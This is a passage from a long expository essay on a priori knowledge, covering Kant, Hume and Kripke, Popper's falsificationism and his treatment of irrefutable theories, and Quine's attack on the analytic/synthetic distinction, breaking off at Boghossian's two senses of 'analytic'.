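# Knowledge from reasoning alone and its standing beside empirical science

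## Ways of knowing: by observation and by reasoning alone

One of the oldest distinctions in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, is between empirical (or *a posteriori*) knowledge, which rests on observation, and *a priori* knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone. The usual examples of empirical knowledge come from the natural sciences, and those of *a priori* knowledge come from logic and mathematics. Philosophers also argue for claims they cannot check by observation, such as claims about what ultimately exists, what would follow in an imagined situation, or how a machine that nobody has built would behave. They disagree about whether such arguments can yield knowledge of the world, and about whether the results are any more secure than scientific theories, which new experiments may overturn.

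Four claims help to compare observation with reasoning alone: "it is sunny"; "if it is sunny, it is sunny"; "nothing is red and green all over at the same time"; and "every event has a cause". Anyone who wants to know whether it is sunny has to look outside or ask someone who has. This isn't necessary for "if it is sunny, it is sunny", which is true in any weather, as is every other sentence of the form "if p, then p".

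The claim about red and green is harder to classify. People accept it without inspecting any coloured objects, yet its form does not guarantee its truth, since "nothing is red and round" has the same form and is false of a ripe tomato. "Every event has a cause" has seemed obvious to many people, although no number of observed causes could establish it, because it covers all events, including those that nobody will ever witness. Many physicists now think it false, because they believe that some subatomic events happen at random.

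### Three distinctions

In *Knowledge, A Priori* (2005), Albert Casullo credits the framework for these questions largely to the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. It consists of three distinctions: an epistemic one about how people justify a belief, a metaphysical one about whether things could have been otherwise, and a semantic one about meaning.

The distinction between a priori and empirical is epistemic. A person has a priori justification for a claim when her grounds include no evidence from the senses, beyond any experience she needed to understand the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* calls these exceptions "enabling experiences". Most people learn what "red" and "green" mean by seeing coloured things, but those experiences are not their evidence that the colours exclude each other. Memory, introspection and other people's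 testimony also count as experience here, so someone who takes a theorem on trust from a textbook knows it empirically.

Kant, in *Critique of Pure Reason* (1787), warns against calling a prediction a priori merely because someone reasoned their way to it before the event. A man who digs away the foundations of his house can tell that it will fall without waiting for it to fall. Kant says he does not know this completely a priori, because he first had to learn from experience that bodies are heavy.

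Two people can also know the same claim in different ways. In his 1970 lectures *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke imagines a computer that reports that a certain number is prime. A user who trusts the report relies on the laws of physics and the machine's construction, so her belief is empirical. A mathematician who does the calculation can hold the same belief a priori. Strictly, then, "a priori" describes a person's grounds for a belief, and an "a priori truth" is one that someone could know on a priori grounds.

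The metaphysical distinction is between necessary claims, which could not have been false, and contingent claims, which are true but could have been false. The distinction does not depend on anyone's grounds for believing them. It is a contingent truth that Kripke gave his lectures, because he might not have given them. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two prime numbers. On the ordinary view of mathematics, each of these numbers either is such a sum or is not, and no change in history would alter that. The conjecture is therefore necessarily true or necessarily false, and Kripke could work this out in 1970 without knowing which.

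The semantic distinction concerns what makes a claim true. An analytic claim is true by virtue of meaning alone, while a synthetic claim is true partly because of how the world is. A common test is to swap words for their synonyms and see whether a truth of logic results. "All vixens are female" passes, since it becomes "all female foxes are female". So does "every effect has a cause", if an effect is by definition the result of a cause. "Every event has a cause" does not pass, because an event is only a change in something, and the claim about red and green does not pass either. (The American philosopher W. V. Quine later denied that anyone could draw this line clearly.)

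Moser (1998), in *A priori*, warns against confusing the a priori with the necessary, the analytic, the innate or the certain. The confusion with certainty is the most tempting. A reader who has followed a proof step by step has a priori grounds for believing its conclusion without being certain of it, because she may have missed a mistake.

### Hume's two classes and Kant's third

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, David Hume divided everything we can know into two classes, a division now often called Hume's fork. "Relations of ideas" include geometry and arithmetic. People can discover by thought alone that three times five is half of thirty, and this would be true whatever the universe contained. "Matters of fact" are claims that anyone can deny without contradiction. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" is intelligible, so nobody can prove it false by reasoning.

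Hume concluded that reasoning alone cannot tell us what effects a thing will have. He imagined Adam, with perfect powers of reason but no experience, looking at water. Adam could not infer from its fluidity or transparency that it could drown him. By Hume's test, "every event has a cause" also belongs with the matters of fact, since the idea of something happening without a cause involves no contradiction.

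Kant thought that Hume's two classes of claims left something out. Claims can be a priori or empirical, and analytic or synthetic, which gives four combinations. Kant rejected the empirical analytic combination because it would be absurd to consult experience about a claim that can be settled by examining the concept. Analytic claims known a priori and synthetic claims known by experience correspond roughly to Hume's two classes. The remaining combination is synthetic a priori claims, which go beyond the concepts they contain but which people can know without evidence from the senses.

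Kant put "every event has a cause" here because the concept of something happening does not contain the concept of a cause. More surprisingly, he also put arithmetic here. Someone who thinks of the sum of 7 and 5 thinks of uniting two numbers, but analysing that thought will never yield 12. He has to count, for instance on his fingers. Kant thought this was even clearer with large numbers, where nobody supposes that the answer is already in mind.

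Kant held that claims such as 7 + 5 = 12 are a priori, even if we use our fingers to work them out, because they are necessary, and experience teaches us that a thing is so but not that it could not be otherwise. Casullo objects that even if experience cannot show that a claim is necessary, it does not follow that experience cannot show that the claim is true. A person can tell by reflection alone that "Kant is a philosopher" is contingent, since she can easily conceive of Kant in another trade, but she still has to learn from experience that it is true. Likewise, someone might need reasoning to see that 7 + 5 must be 12, and yet learn by counting that it is 12. Casullo also doubts that experience teaches only what is actually the case, since scientific laws cover what would happen in circumstances that never arise. Kant has therefore not ruled out other ways of knowing arithmetic, though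 it may still be a priori.

Rationalists think that some synthetic claims can be known a priori, and their main disagreement with empiricists is that empiricists deny this. Bonjour (2005), in *A priori knowledge and justification, recent work on*, distinguishes moderate empiricists, who accept a priori justification only for analytic claims, from radical empiricists, who follow Quine and accept none.

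The claim about red and green has become a standard test case because it seems neither analytic nor learned from a survey of objects. Gilbert Harman, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks the claim is false because an object could look red all over from one angle and green all over from another. The entry's reply is that looking red is not the same as being red, and that such an object is neither red all over nor green all over. That reply seems right, but it depends on what it means to be red all over, and a moderate empiricist would welcome an answer that depends on meaning.

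### Where the distinctions come apart

Kant took necessity as a sure sign of a priori knowledge, and Kripke said in his lectures that very few philosophers distinguished the necessary from the a priori. His best-known example of a necessary truth known through observation, in the third lecture of *Naming and Necessity*, is that water is H2O.

People originally identified water by its look, feel and taste, and chemists later discovered its composition. Kripke thinks that if we found a substance with the same look, feel and taste but a different atomic structure, we would call it fool's water, just as we call iron pyrites fool's gold. He also thinks that if such a substance had filled the lakes, the lakes would not have contained water. So, given that water is in fact H2O, it could not have been anything else. The claim that water is H2O is therefore necessary, but nobody could have known it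 without doing some chemistry.

Kripke argues that the objection that water might have turned out to be something other than H2O confuses two possibilities. He develops this answer at length for Hesperus and Phosphorus, two names for the planet Venus. Observers with exactly the same evidence as ours could have been looking at two different planets, but then the names would have stood for other things, and Venus would still have been identical to itself. We can know by reasoning alone that *if* Hesperus is Phosphorus, it is so necessarily, but astronomers had to discover by observation that Hesperus is Phosphorus.

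The argument depends on accepting Kripke's descriptions of imagined cases, and some readers would rather say that there could have been a different kind of heat or gold from the kind we have. Kripke suggests that they restate the claim as one about "our heat", which does not change the main point.

Kripke's case in the other direction, that some contingent truths can be known a priori, is weaker. Suppose someone introduces the metre by stipulating that one metre is the length of a certain stick in Paris, stick S, at a certain time. On Kripke's account, the stipulation uses the stick to pick out a length. "One metre" then stands for that length, rather than meaning "the length of S", even when we talk about situations in which the stick is longer or shorter. If someone had heated S beforehand, S would not have been one metre long, so "S is one metre long" is contingent. Yet the person who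 made the stipulation seems to know it without measuring anything, and Kripke concluded that it is known a priori.

An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* sets out an objection and notes that Laurence BonJour made a similar one in 1998. According to the objection, the person who fixed the metre by stick S knows only empirically that S is one metre long. He may know a priori that *if* he fixed the metre by S, then S is one metre long. But to drop the "if", he needs to know that he did fix it that way. He knows by introspection what he intended, and by observation that there was a stick, since if he had hallucinated it, he would have fixed nothing.

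Salmon (2020), in *Naming and Non-necessity*, supposes that the person has never seen S and believes it is about an inch long. The person can still make the stipulation and know that the sentence "S is one metre long" is true, but he does not know how long the stick is. Kripke himself had doubts, and admitted in a footnote that it seems plausible that nobody learns a new fact about the world just by setting up a system of measurement.

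The metre stick therefore looks like a poor example, though better ones exist. Gareth Evans discussed sentences such as "if the post is actually red, then it is red". Here "actually" makes the first half about the world as it is. Suppose the post is red. If someone had painted it green instead, it would still be true that the post is red in *this* world, but false that the post was red, so the conditional is contingent. Yet anyone who understands the conditional can see that it is true. Salmon accepts examples of this kind. But nobody can learn the post's colour from such a sentence, so these examples are of little help to a rationalist who hopes to learn about the world by reasoning alone.

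### Mistaken and defeated a priori beliefs

A priori justification does not guarantee truth. It seems obvious that removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, and that a single grain is not a heap. But if we start with a heap of ten thousand grains and remove them one at a time, the first claim implies that the last remaining grain is still a heap. These claims cannot all be true, although each seems justified by itself.

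A priori justification can also be defeasible, meaning that a person can lose it in light of further evidence or argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Kant may have had good a priori grounds for believing that every event has a cause, but that people who know modern physics no longer do. Many philosophers would say something similar about Euclid's geometry. Testimony, which is empirical evidence, can also defeat a priori justification. For example, a mathematician may have good reason to believe her own proof until excellent colleagues tell her that it contains an error.

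One example in the entry challenges the old thesis that knowledge is simply justified true belief. A student hid a new tattoo from her mother and threw away the receipt. Her mother found a tattoo receipt with no name on it, which belonged to the student's boyfriend, and concluded that her daughter had a tattoo. The mother's belief was true and she had good evidence for it, but she did not know that her daughter had a tattoo. An actual incident, known through experience, thus counts against a thesis that philosophers had accepted by reflection.

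Some philosophers would not call a justification a priori if observation could defeat it, so it helps to distinguish two senses of the term. A claim is *weakly* a priori for someone who has justification for it without evidence from the senses. It is *strongly* a priori if, in addition, no evidence from the senses could refute it. Hilary Putnam and Philip Kitcher include the stronger condition in the concept of the a priori. In Kitcher's version, a person with a priori justification may ignore empirical information about the kind of world she lives in.

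Casullo's argument for the weaker notion starts from the fact that people can know the same theorem by proof or from a textbook. A second textbook that contradicts the first can defeat the reader's justification. So there can be empirical evidence against the theorem strong enough to defeat a belief that has just enough support to count as knowledge. The same evidence should also defeat a belief that has just that much support from a proof. The stronger definition rules this out, so it cannot allow that people can know the same theorem either way.

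An analogy in the earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the weaker notion easier to accept. Imagine people who have only touch and a bat-like sonar. Their sonar-based beliefs are not based on touch, but touch may still correct them. In the same way, a belief can be independent of observation and still be open to correction by it. The difference matters for later arguments, because evidence that a claim is open to revision counts against its being strongly a priori but not against its being weakly a priori.

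### A priori claims and untestable claims

Moser (2011), in *A priori*, calls a priori knowledge "nonempirical". This is ordinary usage, but it can be confused with that of the philosopher of science Karl Popper, who called a claim non-empirical if it is compatible with every possible observation. Popper's term concerns what could count against a claim, whatever grounds people have for believing it. A claim can be non-empirical in either sense alone or in both.

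| Claim | Grounds people offer | Could an observation conflict with it? |
|---|---|---|
| If it is sunny, it is sunny | A priori | No |
| The quantity of matter stays the same through every change | A priori, in Kant's view | Yes: careful weighing before and after a change could show a difference |
| All crows are black | Empirical | Yes: a white crow |
| Somewhere, at some time, there is a golden sphere a mile across | None | No: no finite search covers every place and time |
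| There are mountains on the far side of the Moon (in 1900) | Empirical, by analogy with the near side | Yes, but nobody could yet make it |

Kant's principle about matter shows that a claim argued for a priori can still be tested by experiment. The golden sphere shows that a claim may have nothing in its favour even if no observation could refute it, so being hard to refute is not a reason to believe a claim.

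Evidence can defeat the justification for a claim without contradicting the claim itself. "Every event has a cause" is an example. A physicist who finds no cause for the decay of a particular atom has not contradicted it, since she may have missed the cause, and by Popper's standard the claim is untestable. But the success of a theory that does without such causes can still weaken the grounds for believing it.

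A claim can seem untestable when people only lack the means to test it. In 1900, people knew what observation would show whether there were mountains on the far side of the Moon, but nobody could make it. The Soviet probe Luna 3 sent back the first photographs of the far side in 1959.

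## Popper: why scientific laws stay provisional and how untestable theories can be criticised

Karl Popper (1902–1994), a Viennese philosopher who spent most of his career in London, argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959, first published in German in 1934) that scientists can refute laws of nature but never establish them. A law covers every place and time, so no observations can prove it in the way that the Luna 3 probe could show what was on the far side of the Moon. Popper later asked how anyone could argue rationally about philosophical theories, which observation cannot even refute.

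### Refuting and verifying a law

No number of observations can verify "all ravens are black", because the next raven may be white, but a single white raven would refute it. A single white raven would also verify "there are white ravens", which no number of black ravens could refute. The two cases are connected because denying that all ravens are black means saying that some raven is not black.

Popper compares laws of nature to prohibitions. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to "there is no perpetual motion machine". The more a law rules out, the more information it contains about the world, and the more chances there are to refute it. He therefore proposes to call a theory scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it conflicts with some possible observation.

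Popper's favourite example was a test of Einstein's theory of gravity, which he recalls in a lecture, *Science* (1957). The theory implied that light bends as it passes the Sun, so stars that appear close to the Sun should look slightly out of place. The Sun is normally too bright for us to see these stars, but during an eclipse in 1919 astronomers photographed them and compared their positions with those in night-time photographs. If there had been no shift, the theory would have been wrong.

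Popper contrasts this with the psychology of Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. An Adlerian could say that a man who drowns a child needed to prove he dared to commit a crime, and that a man who risks his life to save a child needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that an Adlerian could not explain in this way, so he thought the many cases that fitted the theory did not support it.

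### Basic statements

A law by itself does not predict what anyone will see at a particular place. If there were no swans, "all swans are white" and "all swans are black" would both be true. A report such as "there is a black swan on this pond now" can contradict a law. Popper calls such a report a *basic statement*, meaning a statement that some observable thing or event is present in a definite region of space and time.

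People can be wrong about basic statements too. The black swan may be a white one covered in oil. Someone can wash the bird to check, but the result is another basic statement, which someone else could question. Popper sees no natural end to this. In practice, researchers stop at statements that are easy to check and agree to accept them. He compares this decision to a jury's verdict, which follows rules meant to bring out the truth, and which a court can overturn. He also compares science to a building on piles in a swamp. The builders stop driving the piles down once the piles can carry the building, even if they haven't reached rock.

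Popper also claims that experience can lead people to accept a basic statement but cannot justify it any more than "thumping the table" can. This is hard to believe, because someone who sees a black swan a few metres away seems to have an excellent reason to think that one is there. The claim also fits badly with Popper's view that science aims at truth. Imre Lakatos, a younger colleague of his in London, objected that a theory "falsified" by a mere decision may still be true, so scientists could discard a true theory and keep a false one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, which reports the objection, describes Popper's view as a form of conventionalism.

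Popper can reply that researchers are always free to reopen the question. But if observation gives them no reasons, it is unclear why their second decision should be any better than their first. The rest of his account does not depend on the claim that observation gives no reasons, and it is more plausible if observation gives defeasible reasons for basic statements.

If basic statements are uncertain, so are the refutations that rest on them. The philosopher Carl Hempel inferred that refutation and confirmation have the same standing. Joseph Agassi, once Popper's research assistant, rejects this in *Karl Raimund Popper (1902–1994)* because failing to disprove a theory shows only that it may be true. Agassi is right about the logic, though in practice a refutation is only as certain as the report it rests on. One true report of a black swan proves that "all swans are white" is false, but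 a million true reports of white swans don't settle whether it is true.

### Neptune and auxiliary assumptions

A failed prediction does not always mean that the theory is wrong. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus did not keep to the orbit they had calculated from Newton's theory. Instead of giving up the theory, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and worked out where it must be. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune there. The original calculation had assumed that no other planet was near enough to matter. A further premise like this, needed to get a prediction from a theory, is called an *auxiliary assumption*.

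Popper regarded the discovery as a severe test that Newton's theory had passed. Lakatos asked what would have happened if Galle had found nothing. He thought that astronomers would have blamed the Earth's atmosphere, or a belt of asteroids that hid the planet, and kept the theory. In his view, scientists surround an important theory with a "protective belt" of auxiliary assumptions, which they are willing to change, and they abandon the theory only when the whole line of research gradually grinds to a halt. (Quine drew a more radical conclusion from the role of auxiliary assumptions.)

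According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper accepted that scientists may save a theory by changing an auxiliary assumption, as long as the change leads to new predictions that could fail. Proposing the unknown planet met this condition because astronomers could look for it. He objected to *ad hoc* changes, which explain a failure away and predict nothing new. He accused Marxists of making such changes. They had expected the first communist revolutions in the most developed economies, and when capitalism survived there, they could blame counter-revolutionaries without making a new prediction.

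By Popper's standard, even the asteroid belt would have been a respectable suggestion, since astronomers could have looked for that as well. His rule therefore does not tell anyone when to stop making such suggestions. Le Verrier later tried to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit by another unknown planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, but astronomers kept Newton's theory until Einstein explained the orbit without an extra planet. Lakatos seems right that a single failed prediction rarely makes scientists abandon a major theory. But this is compatible with Popper's complaint about excuses that have no testable consequences of their own.

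### Corroboration

Popper calls a theory *corroborated* when it has survived serious attempts to refute it. The severity of the tests matters more than their number. He considers Robert Millikan's value for the charge of the electron better corroborated than "all crows are black" because a precise number could so easily have been wrong, even though far more people have seen black crows than have measured the charge. Repeating a test adds little corroboration, but testing the theory in a new field can add a great deal.

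For Popper, a theory's corroboration is a record of how it has done in tests so far, and does not predict how it will do in the next one. His main illustration in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) is Newton's theory, which made very exact predictions for two centuries. Kant thought it was certainly true, and so did the mathematician Henri Poincaré in the early twentieth century. Then Einstein showed that a very different theory could explain the same observations. Kant had tried to explain how people could know Newton's physics a priori. Popper answers that they did not know it at all, because Newton had invented a theory and tested it against nature, and another theory might do better.

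Scientific laws are provisional but not arbitrary. Popper observes that old experiments never suddenly start to give new results. Instead, new experiments contradict the old theory, and its successor has to explain the old results as well as the new ones. Newton's theory is still a good enough approximation for most purposes. Scientists keep a well-tested law because it is the best they have, and give it up when it fails and someone finds a better one.

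### Do laws have probability zero?

Popper also denied the common view that a law that has passed many severe tests is at least *probably* true. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he argued that in an infinite universe every universal law has probability zero, whatever the evidence.

We can think of "all ravens are black" as an endless list of claims: the first raven is black, the second raven is black, and so on. Suppose that each claim has a 99% chance of being true, and that the claims are independent, so knowing the colour of one raven doesn't help us predict the colour of another. The chance that a hundred ravens are all black is then about 37%, and for a thousand ravens it is about 1 in 23,000. For any starting figure below 100%, the chance approaches zero as the number of ravens grows.

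Evidence cannot raise the probability of a law if that probability starts at zero. The probability of a law given some evidence is the probability that the law and the evidence are both true, divided by the probability of the evidence. If the law has probability zero, the probability that both are true is also zero, and so is the result.

The weak point is the assumption of independence. Bayesians, who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them in light of evidence, need not accept it. Popper reports an objection of this kind, which he associates with Harold Jeffreys, that nobody could learn from experience if the assumption were correct.

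A Bayesian might start by giving the law itself a *prior probability* (its probability before the evidence comes in) of 1%, and suppose that if the law is false, each raven has an even chance of being black. If the first ten ravens she sees are all black, the probability of the law rises to about 91%, because ten black ravens in a row would be very unlikely if the law were false. The mathematics of probability allows this.

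Popper has two replies. The first is that people can learn from experience which laws survive severe tests, even if this makes no law more probable. The second is that the Bayesian has assumed that unobserved ravens are likely to resemble observed ones. This assumption is not a truth of logic, and experience cannot support it without circularity because, as Hume argued, any argument from experience already relies on it. It would have to be what Kant called a synthetic a priori principle, and Popper did not believe in those.

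He also gives a version of the argument that does not assume independence. If every possible proportion of black ravens is equally likely, the chance that all of *n* ravens are black is 1/(*n* + 1), which also approaches zero as *n* grows. But people can still learn from observation on this assumption, because after ten black ravens the chance that the next one is black is 11/12. Rudolf Carnap, a leading defender of inductive logic, accepted that observed cases make the next case more likely even though the law has probability zero. Jeffreys's objection therefore fails if it means that giving laws probability zero makes all learning impossible.

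Still, Popper has not shown that laws must have probability zero. The assumption that observing one raven gives us no information about others is a claim about the world, just like the assumption that ravens resemble each other. So is the assumption that all proportions are equally likely. His argument does show that a prior above zero needs some basis beyond logic.

Popper had another reason not to judge theories by their probability, and it holds whatever the priors are. A claim can never be more probable than a weaker claim that follows from it. For example, "All planets move in ellipses" cannot be more probable than "Mars moves in an ellipse". If scientists wanted only high probabilities, they would do best to imitate fortune-tellers, whose predictions are so vague that they can hardly fail. Bayesians can accept this and still use probabilities to choose between rival theories that have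 about the same amount of content.

### Five theories that nobody can refute

All this concerns theories that observation could refute. In "On the Status of Science and of Metaphysics", a chapter of *Conjectures and Refutations*, Popper discusses five that it could not:

- *Determinism*: the present state of the world fixes its future down to the smallest detail.
- *Idealism*: the world is my dream.
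- *Irrationalism*: reason cannot tell us what things are like in themselves, but instinct, emotion or poetic inspiration can.
- *Voluntarism*: we know ourselves as will, and the world in itself is will.
- *Nihilism*: in boredom we know ourselves as nothing, and the world in itself is nothing.

Popper thinks that all five theories are both false and irrefutable. One might object that a rational person should either refute a theory or admit that it may be true. Popper answers that a theory can be irrefutable without being true. Determinism and its opposite, indeterminism, are both irrefutable, but they cannot both be true.

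Popper argues that a claim can be irrefutable and still be false, in either of two senses of "irrefutable". In the first sense, the claim does not contradict itself. "Today is Monday" and "today is not Monday" are both irrefutable in this sense, but one of them is false. In the second sense, the claim is compatible with every possible observation. His best example of a false claim of this kind is that there is a Latin formula which cures all diseases when pronounced with the right ritual.

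Like the earlier claim about a golden sphere, this is a *pure existential statement*. It asserts that something exists, but not where or when, so no number of failed attempts can refute it. The claim becomes testable once someone specifies the formula and how to pronounce it. Connecting an existential claim to a theory can also help. According to Popper, chemists had looked in vain for element 72 (hafnium) until Niels Bohr used his theory to predict some of its properties, which helped them discover it.

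Popper thinks it reasonable to believe that there is no healing formula, because everything we know about diseases counts against it. He is less interested in failed searches. He says learned men believed in the philosopher's stone for almost two thousand years, and that their failure to find it proves nothing. But a failed search can still be good evidence that something does not exist, if the search would probably have found it. Popper cannot easily say this, because he rejected the idea that evidence makes theories more or less probable.

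### Judging a theory as the solution to a problem

Popper divides theories into three groups according to how people can tell whether a theory is true. People try to refute a mathematical theory and, if they fail, try to prove it. The result is usually final, because few faulty proofs go unnoticed for long. For an empirical theory, people can also use observations. They can't expect to prove or refute a philosophical theory, so it is not obvious how they could tell whether it is true.

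Popper's solution is to ask what problem an untestable theory is supposed to solve. People who knew nothing about the problems Newton was working on could not sensibly discuss even his equations. Once people know the problem, they can ask whether the theory solves it, whether another theory solves it better, and whether the theory has only moved the problem elsewhere. They can also ask whether the theory is simple and fruitful, and whether it contradicts other philosophical theories that they need for other problems.

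Determinism is an example of an irrefutable theory. Kant thought that anyone with full knowledge of a person's mind, body and circumstances could predict her behaviour as reliably as an eclipse, and that we fail only because we know less about people than about the solar system. In effect, he claimed that there is a true description of her present state from which, together with the true laws of nature, her future actions follow. Popper calls this a pure existential statement, and it is even harder to settle than the claim about the healing formula. A cure would at least be evidence that someone had found the formula, but someone who had found Kant's description could never be sure of it, because the next prediction might fail. That helps to explain why indeterminism is irrefutable too.

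A critic could demand that Kant produce the description. Popper thinks this would be a mistake, since it assumes that people can only discuss theories they can test. It is better to ask why Kant was a determinist. Kant believed that determinism followed from Newton's theory, but he was never happy with it because he also believed that people are morally free. So the critic can ask whether determinism does follow from Newton's theory. Popper thinks that if it does not, Kant would have given up determinism, although logic would not have forced him to.

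Popper treats idealism in the same way. Hume did not want to conclude that the world is a dream. His belief that all knowledge comes from sense impressions and the associations between them drove him towards idealism, because he could not infer a world outside the mind from these. The critic can therefore offer a better theory of how people learn, one that does not lead to idealism.

### Knowledge or preference?

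These criticisms take away people's reasons for believing in determinism or idealism, but they do not show that either is false. Someone who loses her only reason for believing in determinism should suspend judgement, unless she also has a reason to believe the opposite. Popper was convinced that determinism is false, so he needed a separate reason for that belief.

Judging untestable theories by their fruitfulness is unlikely to help Popper. In 1934 he had written that belief in causality seems more fertile than the indeterminism of the physicist Werner Heisenberg, because it encourages scientists to keep looking for laws. Determinism might well be the more fruitful theory, but that would not make it true, since a false belief can also encourage useful research. Simplicity raises a similar doubt, because Popper gives no reason to think that the simpler of two untestable theories is more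 likely to be true.

Botha (1986), in *"Bewitching" or Confusing Metaphysics?*, objects that Popper needs a criterion to separate good metaphysics from bad, as well as the one that separates science from metaphysics. She also argues that critics always rely on standards from their own philosophical framework. Popper's examples partly answer this, since his criticisms start from problems that Kant and Hume themselves cared about. But this works only when the critic and the defender agree on what the problem is, and a convinced idealist may not see idealism as an unwelcome result.

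Popper would not have minded the word "preference", because he thought that nobody could justify a theory in science or philosophy. In both, he thought, people can only choose the theory that has best withstood criticism. But a scientist's preferred theory can fail an experiment, and there is no comparable test for a preferred answer to the problem of idealism.

The philosopher John Watkins pointed out that a doctrine compatible with every observation can conflict with a testable theory, so observation can still bear on it indirectly. For example, the claim that some verbal formula cures all diseases conflicts with the theory that no words can cure rabies. That theory is testable, since a recovery after an incantation would count against it, and what biologists have learned about the virus supports it. People therefore have good grounds to reject the claim, even though no observation contradicts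 it. By ordinary standards, which allow justification to be defeasible, they know that no such formula exists.

Determinism is a harder case. Many physicists interpret quantum theory as meaning that atoms decay at random, which conflicts with determinism. But the predictions they have tested are about how often atoms decay. Popper warns that the success of such predictions does not show that single events are undetermined, just as successfully predicting how often pennies land heads does not show that nothing determines each toss.

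It is also easy to create a conflict artificially. "All ravens are black, and determinism is false" is a testable claim that contradicts determinism, but black ravens are no evidence against determinism. A conflict with a well-tested theory counts against a doctrine only if the theory needed the conflicting part to pass its tests. Whether quantum theory needs indeterminism is disputed, because deterministic versions of it make the same predictions.

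## Quine: no statement is immune to revision

Popper thought the laws of physics are provisional. The American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) held that the laws of logic and mathematics are provisional too. He argued against the logical positivists, who believed that all knowledge of the world comes from observation but that people can know logic and mathematics without it.

### Ayer and Carnap on a priori truth

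Empiricists need an answer to Kant's argument that mathematics is necessary and so cannot rest on observation. In *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), the English philosopher A. J. Ayer saw two possible answers. Empiricists could deny that mathematical truths are necessary, but they would then have to explain why everyone thinks they are. Or they could accept the necessity, hold that these truths contain no information about the world, and explain how such statements can be true, useful and surprising.

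Ayer thought that all a priori truths are analytic and give no information about the world. "Either some ants are parasitic or none are" is true whatever ants are like, so it tells us nothing about ants. He thought such truths surprise us only because our minds are limited. For example, 91 × 79 = 7189 follows from the meanings of the symbols, but most people have to work it out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, he rejected synthetic a priori knowledge throughout his career, in the tradition of Locke and Hume.

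In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Rudolf Carnap (1950) applied a similar idea to questions about what exists. He says that people who want to talk about a new kind of thing need new words and rules for using them, which he calls a *linguistic framework*. Questions asked within a framework are *internal* questions. People with the framework for numbers can ask whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred and answer by reasoning from the rules, while those with the framework for ordinary objects can ask whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk and answer by looking.

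"Are there numbers?" has a trivial answer as an internal question, since five is a number. Philosophers who argue about it must therefore be asking whether the whole system of numbers is real, which Carnap calls an *external* question. He could not think of any evidence that both sides would accept as relevant, so he concluded that the only genuine question is whether to use the framework, which depends on how useful it is. For example, every measurement of length gives a fraction, so physicists could do without numbers such as √2 and never contradict a measurement. But they would then have no number for the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1, and geometry would become very complicated.

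Carnap agreed with Quine that people can change their logic. His "principle of tolerance" allows anyone to build a logic as long as they state its rules. *Carnap, Quine, and Williamson* (Kemp, 2023) connects this principle with the distinction between internal and external questions. But in Carnap's view, someone who changes their logic has adopted a new language and has not discovered that the old logic was false. This view assumes a clear difference between changing one's language and changing one's mind about the world, and so between analytic and synthetic claims.

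### The circle of definitions

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, argues that nobody has managed to explain this difference. He starts with "no unmarried man is married", which stays true whatever we put in place of "man" and "married", as in "no unhappy dog is happy". He calls such sentences logical truths and does not dispute them here. He questions sentences like "no bachelor is married", which do not stay true under every such replacement. Such sentences become logical truths when we replace words with synonyms, in this case "bachelor" with "unmarried man". So to understand "analytic", we need to know what makes two expressions synonyms.

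A dictionary that defines "bachelor" as "unmarried man" records that the two expressions are already synonyms, because people who write dictionaries report how others use words. The definition therefore can't explain what makes them synonyms. Quine allows that a definition does create synonyms in one case, when someone introduces a new symbol as an abbreviation.

Another answer is that two expressions are synonyms if we can swap them in any sentence without making a true sentence false. (Quine sets aside sentences about the words themselves, such as "'bachelor' has fewer than ten letters".) Suppose every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and vice versa. In a language that only describes which things have which features, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" would then pass this test even though they differ in meaning.

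The substitution test for synonymy becomes stronger if the language contains the word "necessarily". "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a kidney" is false. Quine's opponents, however, explained "necessarily" as "it is analytic that", so they cannot use it to explain "analytic". Kripke later gave philosophers a different understanding of necessity, but the test still fails. If water is necessarily H2O, we can swap "water" and "H2O" after "necessarily" without changing whether the sentence is true, even though the two terms are not synonyms.

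Carnap thought that the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences was clear in artificial languages, whose rules specify which sentences are analytic. Quine replied that such rules only list sentences and do not explain what it means to call them analytic.

### Can a distinction be real if nobody can define it?

Quine concluded that belief in a boundary between analytic and synthetic claims was an article of faith. *In Defense of a Dogma* (Grice and Strawson, 1956) replies that this does not follow from the failure to define the boundary. Few people could define "morally wrong" without using words like "blameworthy", or "true" without words like "false" or "fact", but nobody infers that these words are meaningless. If "means the same as" made no sense, calling a translation correct would make no sense either.

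They also try to explain the distinction without using any of the words in Quine's circle. Suppose someone says her neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult part of mathematical logic. We would not believe her, but the child could change our minds by explaining the theory and answering questions about it. Now suppose she says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that she means it literally. No child she could show us would convince us. Rather than disbelieve her, we would fail to understand her, and we would begin to think that she did not know what the words meant.

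Grice and Strawson add that philosophers largely agree about which sentences are analytic, even when they meet new examples, so the word must mark some difference. Pigden, in *Two Dogmatists*, objects that such agreement does not show a single real difference behind it. People could learn to apply one word to sums, definitions and logical truths, even if these had nothing deeper in common. The objection is fair, but the example of the three-year-old does not depend on the argument from agreement. Grice and Strawson seem right that there are clear cases on each side.

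Ayer needed more than clear cases, though. He needed the truth of analytic statements to be independent of the world. Boghossian (1996), in *Analyticity Reconsidered*, distinguishes two senses of "analytic". A sentence is *metaphysically* analytic if its meaning alone makes it true, and *epistemically* analytic if understanding it is enough to justify believing it.

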